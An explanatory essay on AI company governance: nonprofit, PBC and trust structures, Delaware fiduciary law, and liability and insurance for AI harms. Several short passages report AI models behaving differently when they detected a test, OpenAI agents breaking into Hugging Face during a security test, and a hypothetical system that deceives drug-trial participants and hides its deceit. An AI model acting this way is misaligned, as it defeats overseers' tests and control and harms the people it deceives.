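# Whether AI needs different governance and ownership from other technologies

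## The question and the legal forms a company can take

Most carmakers, rocket companies and social networks are ordinary for-profit companies, owned by investors who elect a board to run them. Public rules limit what these companies may do to everyone else. Several frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, took a different form. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still appoints the board of its for-profit business. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and trustees with no financial stake in it elect a majority of its board. The founders of both gave much the same reason, which was that a company that looks only to profit would handle AI's risks badly. People disagree about whether they are right, and about whether the remedy is to change who owns the companies, the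 laws that bind them, or both.

The comparison with other industries came up in a federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company and its leaders, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). During the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit. Musk said yes, and agreed that he considers all of them "socially beneficial" (Ortutay, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026). Savitt then asked why Musk had not started a nonprofit in the eight years since leaving OpenAI. Musk answered that he thought he had done so with OpenAI, "but they stole it".

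Musk testified that he could have founded OpenAI as a business like his others but "deliberately chose" not to, "for the public good" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). He thought AI was dangerous and wanted a counterweight to Google, which he believed had all the money, computers and talent at the time. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was sceptical. With the jury out of the room, she pointed out to Musk's lawyers that their client was "creating a company that is in the exact same space", meaning xAI, which Musk founded as a for-profit in 2023 and which has since become part of SpaceX.

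Under questioning, Musk conceded that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI carries that risk too, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he objected only to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies as such. The exchange is limited evidence for either side. Tesla does some good as an ordinary company, but that tells us little about AI unless the risks are similar. And xAI shows that a founder may call the for-profit form risky and still choose it, so the choice is evidence that the form is attractive, not that it is safe.

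### Three questions and four answers

The courtroom argument conflated three questions that can be settled independently: what rules bind an activity, who controls the company that carries it out, and who receives the gains. A car has to meet the same crash standards whether a billionaire or a charity owns the factory. Musk's testimony treated gains as separate from control. He accepted outside investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm as long as investors' returns were capped, and said that whether this was compatible with a nonprofit "depends on how high the cap is". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, focused on control, testifying that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury was not asked to decide whether AI is dangerous enough to need its own laws.

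The questions matter because of three risks. AI may take over so much paid work, so fast, that many people lose their jobs and cannot find others as good. The few companies with the most capable systems, and the few people who control them, may gain an extreme share of wealth and of power over markets and governments. AI may also cause a catastrophe, either by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or by acting against people in ways no one can stop. A remedy for one risk may not reduce the others. For example, giving every citizen shares in AI companies would spread the wealth but would not prevent anyone from using AI to build a weapon.

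If rules can be ordinary or special, and ownership can be ordinary or special, there are four possible answers.

| | Ordinary ownership | Special ownership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ordinary rules** | Govern AI like other technologies | Mission-driven ownership |
| **Special rules** | Ordinary companies under special public rules | Public or shared control |

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic built mission-driven ownership into their companies. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain the theory behind this choice. A developer that cares only about profit, they argue, will make unsafe choices whenever those are more profitable. So the founders changed who has final say within the company, whatever outside regulation requires.

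Those who prefer special public rules doubt that any company should have the job of defending a democratic society's values. Gabriela Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, argues that democratic societies must build their own laws and institutions instead of relying on private companies. On this view, an AI company can have ordinary owners, as Boeing does.

Many technology investors think AI doesn't need different governance or ownership from other technologies. So do many researchers who expect AI to spread through the economy roughly as electricity and the internet did. They would use existing law on defective products, fraud and monopoly, and add to it when a particular harm appears.

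Supporters of public or shared control want to change both. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* gives states a leading role in creating "Public AI", in response to the concentration of the technology in large, unaccountable companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's milder proposal also combines the two. It would regulate companies more lightly if they have stronger internal governance, and might have the government appoint one or a few directors.

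People's positions often span more than one category in the table. Plenty of people who favour mission-driven companies also want regulation. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, would have the law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board, which is a public rule about a private company's internal governance. The table is still useful for identifying which approach someone emphasises most.

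### The ordinary company

In an ordinary company, shareholders put in the money, elect the board of directors, and own whatever value is left after the company has paid everyone else. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the chief executive. In a young technology company, the most influential shareholders are often venture capital firms, which insist on board seats and on preferred shares with extra rights. Founders can end up owning very little of the company, as in Fan and Nguyen's example of the startup NetScaler, where the venture firm Sequoia came to own 60% and the founder 3%.

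Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's version of these duties matters most. Under the duty of loyalty, for example, a director who owns a warehouse may not have the company rent it at an inflated price. Under the duty of care, directors must critically review the information management gives them before deciding, though the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts generally step in only for gross negligence.

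Lori Will, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, argues in *Back to Basics* (2026) that directors' duties of loyalty and care serve the long-term value of the shareholders' investment. The interests of employees, customers and the environment "can be a means, but not an end". Will reasons that a board could not be held accountable if it could defend any decision by pointing to somebody's interest. Directors pursue shareholder value within the limits set by environmental, labour and consumer laws.

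The business judgment rule makes this less strict than it sounds. A court presumes that directors acted properly, and does not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if they had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith. A shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued over the club president's refusal to install lights for night baseball, alleging that he simply thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court rejected the suit in 1968, leaving the decision to the club.

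An ordinary AI company that held back a model for six months of safety tests would very probably enjoy the same protection, since its board could argue that an accident would ruin the business. So the law rarely prevents caution, but it doesn't require it either, beyond making companies obey other laws. This matters because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and are missing from the company's accounts. The standard example is a factory that can use a cheap, dirty process or a more expensive, cleaner one. Its owners keep all the extra profit from the dirty process but suffer only a small part of the pollution.

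A shareholder of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued to make its directors avoid profits that damage the rest of the economy, arguing that most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that own pieces of the whole economy. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, dismissed the case. The judge held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, and that the usual remedies for externalities are regulation, taxes on the harm, or subsidies for cleaner alternatives. If Delaware tried to limit externalities through company law, firms that objected could incorporate in another state. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees with the result but criticizes the opinion's language as too narrow, since boards remain free to avoid harming outsiders.

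For AI, this leaves a gap of uncertain size. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as "one giant negative externality", because a company that caused a catastrophe would bear only a very small part of the harm. Public law can close the gap. Laster also pointed out that founders can close it by writing different duties into the company's charter.

### Forms that give a purpose legal weight

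A mission statement alone is not enough. Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", which is almost the same wording as Anthropic's charter, yet DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation. Lévesque (2026) makes this comparison in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and argues that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up following the market anyway. Whether these legal forms could do better depends largely on who can enforce them.

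A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge for its services and run a surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus to insiders or investors. A nonprofit hospital, for example, can spend its surplus on a scanner or higher pay for nurses. The rule removes the profit motive, but it also removes most sources of capital, which is a serious handicap in AI because the industry spends so much on computers. A nonprofit also lacks the shareholders who would normally oversee the board and could sue directors or vote them out. Its directors typically choose their own successors.

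State attorneys general fill part of that gap. California Government Code's *Section 12598* (2024) gives that state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets. Most attorneys general can take action against directors who breach their duties, and can have the organisation dissolved or agree to a settlement that requires reforms and regular reports, according to *Charities Regulation 101*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to a statement in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Jennings spent over a year on that review before declaring in October 2025 that she had no objection to the company's new structure. Representing humanity's interest in OpenAI therefore falls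 mainly to Delaware's elected attorney general, with help from California's, and both have other duties.

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, is meant to combine investor ownership with a public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company that names at least one specific public benefit in its charter. (California's code also uses the phrase for a type of nonprofit.) Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. A PBC that makes water filters could sell them at cost in poor countries, and its board could openly say that it did so to prevent disease, whereas an ordinary company's board would have to find some eventual advantage to shareholders.

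The statute treats directors as having done their duty if a balancing decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the people whom the benefit is meant to help, so a village without filters could not sue. At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of its objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well it has done. It need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

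Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million where that is less. At a valuation of $500 billion, a size AI companies have reached, shareholders of a private PBC would need $10 billion of stock to sue, while those of a listed one would need only $2 million. Even shareholders who can sue are investors, and may not mind if the balance tips towards profit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that little in the legal form would stop a company from treating the public benefit as a pretext. That seems right about the PBC on its own, because it gives well-meaning directors more room to pursue the public benefit but puts hardly any pressure on the others.

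Stronger arrangements change who picks the directors. The usual tool is multi-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Meta's publicly traded shares have one vote each, while insiders hold shares with ten. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had majority control with 13.6% of the equity, according to Laster's opinion. Under this structure, someone could hold half the votes with even less equity, one eleventh or about 9%, by owning all the ten-vote shares and no others. Google's 2004 stock market listing persuaded many founders that investors would accept such terms.

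The extra votes can go to a purpose trust instead of a founder. A purpose trust holds property for an aim rather than for particular people, and traditionally the aim is small, such as the upkeep of a grave or the care of a horse. If the property is a special class of voting shares, the trustees can choose directors without owning much of the company or taking any of its profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way, and in Denmark foundations commonly own whole businesses for similar reasons. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think such a trust is more promising than PBC status, because it settles who has power over the people who make the decisions. Its weakness, which nonprofits share, is that neither shareholders nor the public can remove trustees who misread the purpose or lose interest in it.

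## The case for mission-driven ownership of AI companies

OpenAI's founders saw the need to make money as the problem. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2015) described a research group "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", whose members could therefore concentrate on doing good. The founders wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI's Charter of 2018 added the worry that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It also stated, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a duty that directors of ordinary companies do not have under Delaware law.

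By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computers and staff, and it set up a for-profit arm to raise the money. It tried to use contracts to keep its original mission ahead of profit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Directors who held a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

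Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, put the argument in economic terms when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It wrote that customers, workers and suppliers can often bargain with a company over harm it does to them, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge for the harm it suffers. Anthropic expected ordinary boards, which answer to stockholders, to serve everyone else less well as these effects on outsiders, or externalities, grow. It thought AI might create "unprecedentedly large externalities", from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, as well as enormous benefits to health.

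Advocates of mission-driven ownership argue that an AI accident could do more harm than any company could pay for. The choices that affect the risk of an accident, such as when to release a model, are made quickly inside the company and depend on knowledge that outsiders lack, while legislators act years later. They conclude that the people who make those choices should not answer only to people who profit from them.

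### The cost of a delay

Suppose a company with $200 billion in assets has a new model ready. Delaying the release for more safety work would cost it $5 billion. The delay would also cut the chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage, from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Society | The company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most it can lose in the accident | $2 trillion | $200 billion |
| Expected loss avoided by delaying | $10 billion | $1 billion |
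| Cost of delaying | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net result | $5 billion gain | $4 billion loss |

This assumes that courts would make the company pay everything it has. It would then go bankrupt, and the victims would bear the other $1.8 trillion of damage. The delay is worthwhile for society if it cuts the risk by more than 0.25 percentage points, but worthwhile for the company only if it cuts the risk by more than 2.5 points. If the reduction is between those two figures, a company that considers only its own finances will release the model when it should wait.

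The gap is smaller for larger companies. A company with $1 trillion to lose would break even on the same delay, and *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as "worth potentially trillions of dollars". But size only helps if the company expects courts to trace the damage to its model, and it does little about accidents much larger than $2 trillion.

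The example favors delay because it leaves out rivals, who may release a similar model first, and what customers and patients lose by waiting. If the model would speed up medical research, and waiting cost the public more than $5 billion in benefits, releasing it would be right. The reduction of half a percentage point is also invented, and nobody can measure such a number well. If the reduction were a twentieth of a point, the delay would save society only $1 billion. Mission-driven ownership gives directors a reason to care about the figures in the left-hand column, but they still have to estimate them.

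Company disclosures mostly describe risks to the company itself. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, with 69,800 words on risks. It covers catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue AI agents, but as possible costs to Anthropic, as Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. A prospectus is meant to inform investors about such costs. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, would like the company to publish a second document on the harm to everyone else.

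### Knowledge inside the company, and late laws

In principle, a tax or a liability rule could correct the company's incentives from outside. Defenders of mission-driven ownership reply that a regulator would have to know too much too early. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, Anthropic drafts its own rules because it understands its technology better than any regulator does. Anthropic has warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring misses some of its deployments, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. A regulator would need to know all this before a model's release.

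Gadinis also thinks monitoring is the weak point, because insiders at Enron and Lehman Brothers knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Trustees depend on insiders for information too. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidences, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. All three helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers.

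Morley and colleagues also defend the claim that laws come late, writing that AI companies "have yet to be limited from the outside" by the kinds of laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. Every AI law that a government passes and enforces weakens this premise. The remaining argument is about timing. Founders can write a purpose into a company's charter while they control it, but they need outside investors' agreement once those investors hold the votes.

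### Contract failure and shareholder welfare

Two economic theories bear on whether a different kind of owner would help. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the first in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Someone who pays an organisation to feed hungry children abroad cannot easily tell whether the food arrived, so a for-profit supplier could skimp and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to cheat because they are not allowed to pay out the surplus as profit. Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for cases where an ordinary contract does not protect buyers because they cannot judge what they are getting. Nursing homes and day care have a similar problem, since the person who pays is often not the one who receives the care.

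OpenAI in 2015 fits this theory well. Its backers pledged $1 billion for research meant to benefit everyone. They had no good way to check whether it did, but because OpenAI was a nonprofit, they had the assurance that their money would not enrich any owners. Musk's lawsuit was in essence a donor's complaint that this assurance had failed, though the jury rejected it.

Today's AI companies fit Hansmann's account less well. A bank can test whether a model summarises loan documents correctly, but not so easily whether the model behaves differently once the test is over. Gadinis says Anthropic sells trust and predictability to banks, insurers and drugmakers, so these buyers may well value a structure that makes the company more believable. However, a PBC may distribute profits to its shareholders, and Hansmann argued that nonprofits were trustworthy because they could not. At Anthropic only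 the trustees have to be financially disinterested. Another difference is that contract failure harms buyers, whereas a catastrophe mostly hurts people who bought nothing. A perfectly informed customer might still choose the cheaper, riskier model if the risk falls on strangers.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales start from shareholders instead. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, they argue that a company should serve its shareholders' welfare, including their concern for other people, and not just the value of their shares. The Harvard Law Review's 2025 chapter on AI companies, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, builds on their paper. Milton Friedman had argued that companies should pursue only profit, and that shareholders who care about pollution could spend their dividends on cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales object that preventing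 harm is often much cheaper than undoing it. For example, it is easier to leave coal unburned than to remove its pollution from the air. Their argument is stronger for AI, because shareholders could not use their dividends to undo a catastrophe.

In the example, delay leaves shareholders $4 billion worse off and everyone else $9 billion better off. Shareholders would vote for it if they cared about a stranger's dollar at least 44% as much as their own. Many people might, if they felt the outcome depended on them. But a bidder who planned to release the model at once could pay up to $4 billion more for the company than it is worth under a cautious board. Someone with a few hundred shares knows that their decision will not change the outcome, so they sell. Boards that want to avoid a takeover release the model themselves. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift". Their remedies include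 purposes written into the charter, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic built.

The theory explains why a well-meaning founder would want to constrain investors, but its standard is still what shareholders want. If they care little about strangers, maximising their welfare means releasing the model, even though other people bear nine tenths of the expected harm. Anthropic's trust has a broader purpose than shareholder welfare, so its defenders also need the externality argument.

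### What the directors could do

The business judgment rule would almost certainly protect the directors of an ordinary company if they delayed the release, because nobody could prove that the delay was worth only $1 billion to the company. Their legal position would be much weaker if their minutes recorded that the delay would cost shareholders $4 billion and that they had chosen it to protect strangers. They could also release the model without fear of a lawsuit from the people it endangered.

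Directors have less freedom once they decide to sell control of the company. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware ruling, they must then seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, which gives the advantage to a bidder who would skip the delay. Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors faced this kind of pressure when Musk offered to buy the company in 2022.

A PBC's directors have more discretion. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery issued its first decision on their duties, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The court held that *Revlon*'s duty to pursue the highest price does not apply to them (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Their duty to balance competing interests applies even in a sale. The directors in the example could therefore record the full $10 billion in their minutes, delay the release, and turn down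 the higher bid.

But the case shows how little PBC status requires of a board. MPower Financing, a student lender, was running short of cash, and an independent committee of its board accepted financing that would let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better price. They did not challenge how it weighed the public benefit. The court dismissed the claim because the statute protects informed, disinterested decisions. The same protection would probably cover a PBC board that studied the $10 billion and released the model anyway. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, whose firm also advises Anthropic, welcome the flexibility that the ruling gives boards. But that flexibility is less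 reassuring to people whom an accident could harm.

If a trust elects most of a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) board, the directors' legal duties stay the same, but different people can remove them. Investors who lose $4 billion because the board delayed a release cannot vote out the majority that chose the delay, and the trustees may replace directors who rush a release. Anthropic said it added its trust because the PBC form gave its board "legal latitude" but did not make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders.

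The trustees still cannot order a delay. They can replace directors, but that takes time, and they may not be able to replace enough of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the directors tied to the trust as a majority of the board, but Ortutay reports that the trust directly elects only three of seven, and that filling the deciding seat also requires the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The trust also does not change the company's assets, what it would lose by waiting, or the size of the risk.

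Anthropic's best evidence that it would delay a release for safety is that it has already done so. Its founders write in the prospectus that they held back their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". That was a real cost, but a company that needs banks to trust its products might have accepted it under any form of ownership. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors apply a harder test by asking whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target.

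### Turning permission into a duty

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", which makes the PBC sound stricter than it is. The statute requires directors to balance that mission against other interests, including shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the agreement governing the old for-profit arm had put the mission above everything else, and that a PBC's directors have no such duty by default.

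Companies can add a rule that puts the mission first. Under the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). In the example, directors following this rule would leave the company's $5 billion out of the calculation. This is a much stronger commitment than PBC status, provided the board treats the release date as a safety decision and someone enforces the rule.

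The duty is also only as clear as the mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a board could sincerely believe that an early release does that. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that because the mission does not mention safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". Mission statements also change, though neither version of Anthropic's would settle a dispute over a release date. In its 2021 certificate, the company promised AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", which later versions replaced with humanity's "long term benefit" (Willison, 2026).

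### Trustees and staff

Critics of the trust ask who would correct the trustees. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Morley and colleagues describe two outside checks: the company and certain long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. These checks make the trustees answer to the wrong people for this purpose. Stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that they are unlikely to sue trustees who let through a dangerous but profitable release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

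Honest trustees could also be wrong. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity" and may not ask the right questions about it. Trustees who choose like-minded successors would have the same blind spot.

The Harvard Law Review chapter's main objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but gave large stakes to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any investor does, and can do more damage by leaving. If employees owned a tenth of the company in the example and numbered 5,000, the $5 billion delay would cost them $100,000 each on average, and a rival could offer them jobs the same week.

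OpenAI's board faced this kind of power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, by Fan and Nguyen's count, and Altman was back within days. The chapter treats the episode as a likely case of amoral drift, but it notes that its account of motives is speculative. The employees' letter accused the board of undermining the company's mission, and they may have believed this. Whatever their reasons, the board's legal control gave it little practical power once nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

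The chapter considers paying staff in shares that depend on meeting safety goals. These awards typically pay out after three years, but some dangers would take longer to appear. A company could instead pay staff more in cash, raising the money through bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its mission, but few investors would buy them. The chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to private companies.

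## The case for ordinary companies under special public rules

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware who spent much of his career deciding what directors owe to shareholders, looks mainly to people outside company boards for protection against AI. Strine's *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) starts from the fact that profit-seeking companies have sold dangerous new products before, including asbestos, leaded gasoline and opioids. He thinks lawmakers can adapt familiar legal tools to AI. He is more worried that people will trust AI's developers instead of regulating them because the technology is new.

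Strine calls it nonsense to say that shareholders receive only what is left after a company has paid everyone it injured. Shareholders have often made back all their money and more from companies that never paid for the damage they did. If shareholders did receive only what was left, they would have good reason to prevent harm.

Strine's evidence that public rules work includes London's fog, which was really coal smoke and cleared after environmental laws came in. Rules also help companies that want to behave well. When a soccer match has a weak referee, he writes, even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. This is an advantage over mission-driven ownership, because a law can make all competing companies delay a release, at least within one country, while a trust can delay only its own company's.

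Public rules have sometimes come long after the harm began. Londoners breathed coal smoke for centuries before laws cleared the air, and companies went on selling asbestos for decades after doctors had linked it to lung disease. Those harms built up slowly enough for lawmakers to respond eventually, but a sudden catastrophe might not leave them time.

Strine would leave ordinary shareholders in place and improve company boards, for example with a committee of directors who know the industry and watch for harm from the company's main business. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that special ownership creates a conflict that may be unmanageable. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit, then let "self-appointed" people decide how much profit to give up for humanity. A law that required the same sacrifice of every company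 would take that decision away from them.

### What a board cannot control

In December 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated Altman, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded that innovations in company governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda).

No contract can foresee everything, so company law gives someone the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open. In an AI company, the most important decision of this kind might be whether to switch off a dangerous system. Tallarita points out that this right is worthless if the system can no longer be controlled. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed Tallarita's article for Jotwell, adds that boards serve investors fairly well because executive pay, the job market and the threat of a takeover push managers towards profit. Nothing comparable pushes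 them towards safety, and no one represents the public when founders and investors negotiate a charter.

A regulator could not restrain an uncontrollable system either. Tallarita's argument therefore supports controls that apply before a company builds or releases such a system more than it supports lawsuits after harm occurs, and he recommends controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biohazards.

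Tallarita thinks good company governance can help until governments act, and that it is most likely to work by making safety profitable. In November 2026, after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, he and Frazier discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

Carter's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (*Brooklyn Law Review*, 2026) finds voluntary structures such as Anthropic's inadequate against the commercial pressures of AI development. Carter proposes that Delaware create a special "Artificial Intelligence Corporation" to use instead of the ordinary company, with separate boards for management and technical oversight and compulsory checkpoints during development. This supports Strine and Tallarita on the need for legal compulsion, but not the idea that a company's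 internal structure can stay as it is.

### Approval, disclosure and audit

Under ex ante approval, a company needs official permission before it sells a product, as drugmakers do. An AI developer would submit a model's test results, and a regulator would permit the release or demand more work. In the earlier example, a delay costing $5 billion spared society an expected loss of $10 billion but saved the company only $1 billion. A regulator with the same figures would order the delay regardless of how much the company could pay after an accident.

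The regulator would have to estimate the risk, just as a board would, and it would have reason to be too cautious, since the public notices an accident more readily than a delayed cure. Approving AI systems only when they go on sale would also miss dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

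Mandatory disclosure would make developers publish how they test their models and what dangerous abilities they find. Incident-reporting rules would make them tell a regulator about a breach within days, so that other developers could look for the same weakness. These rules require less expertise from the regulator than approving models in advance would, but they don't let it stop a release.

An outside auditor could check whether the disclosures are true. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that an auditor who depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a good rating. The government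 could withdraw the licences of lenient auditors, but it would need the expertise it was relying on auditors to provide in order to spot them.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, prefers to put insurers in charge of checking. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. They wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they had to pay when buildings burned.

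### Making developers pay

Under negligence law, victims generally have to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if it released a model it did not understand. The $1 billion in the example was based on courts taking everything the company had. Under negligence law, the company might save almost nothing by waiting.

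Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their AI causes, however careful they had been. The law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers, and Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as similarly dangerous. A regulator would not need to know the right precautions in advance, because developers would have a financial reason to find them. Strine also favours starting with strict liability, but would later consider a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human judgement alone.

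Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. This objection is serious for ordinary accidents but matters less for a catastrophe, which few victims could insure themselves against anyway.

Strict liability alone cannot make a company pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Strine would make parent companies pay for their subsidiaries and, if the parents could not pay in full, make the individual investors pay. This would leave ownership with ordinary investors but end the limited liability that makes shares attractive to so many people. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil would instead require developers to carry insurance for training as well as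 deployment, so they would need it before they had anything to sell. The insurer could charge more for riskier practices or refuse to cover them. A company that victims cannot sue has little to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

In the example, the delay breaks even only with $1 trillion at stake. A company with $200 billion would therefore need $800 billion of insurance to change its decision, and the insurer would have to charge it a lower premium if it delayed.

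Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, explain that insurers cannot offer cover for extreme losses because they have no long record of AI accidents to set prices from, and because one accident could exhaust their capital. They propose catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money and receive high interest, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil estimate that five large developers could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover. At the top of that range, the bonds would add only $2.5 million to the company's incentive to accept a delay costing $5 billion. If the market grew to $5 billion, the most they suggest it might reach within years, the bonds would add $25 million.

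Insurance is therefore better suited to smaller harms, such as fraud or a limited cyberattack. Weil accepts this but argues that the same precautions often reduce the risk of both smaller and larger harms. He cites the Hugging Face breach, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment led to limited damage but could have contributed to something much worse.

### Charging for near misses

For larger risks, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The developer would compensate those injured and also pay for the risk that a similar system might have hidden its deceit until it could do far more damage.

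In the example, an accident would leave $1.8 trillion of damage unpaid. If there were 100 near misses for every such accident, courts could charge $18 billion for each near miss, which the company could afford. A 1% risk of an accident would then imply one near miss on average. If the delay halved the expected number of near misses as well as the risk of an accident, the company would save $9 billion in expected damages on top of the original $1 billion. Its total saving would equal the $10 billion that society stands to gain, so it would wait.

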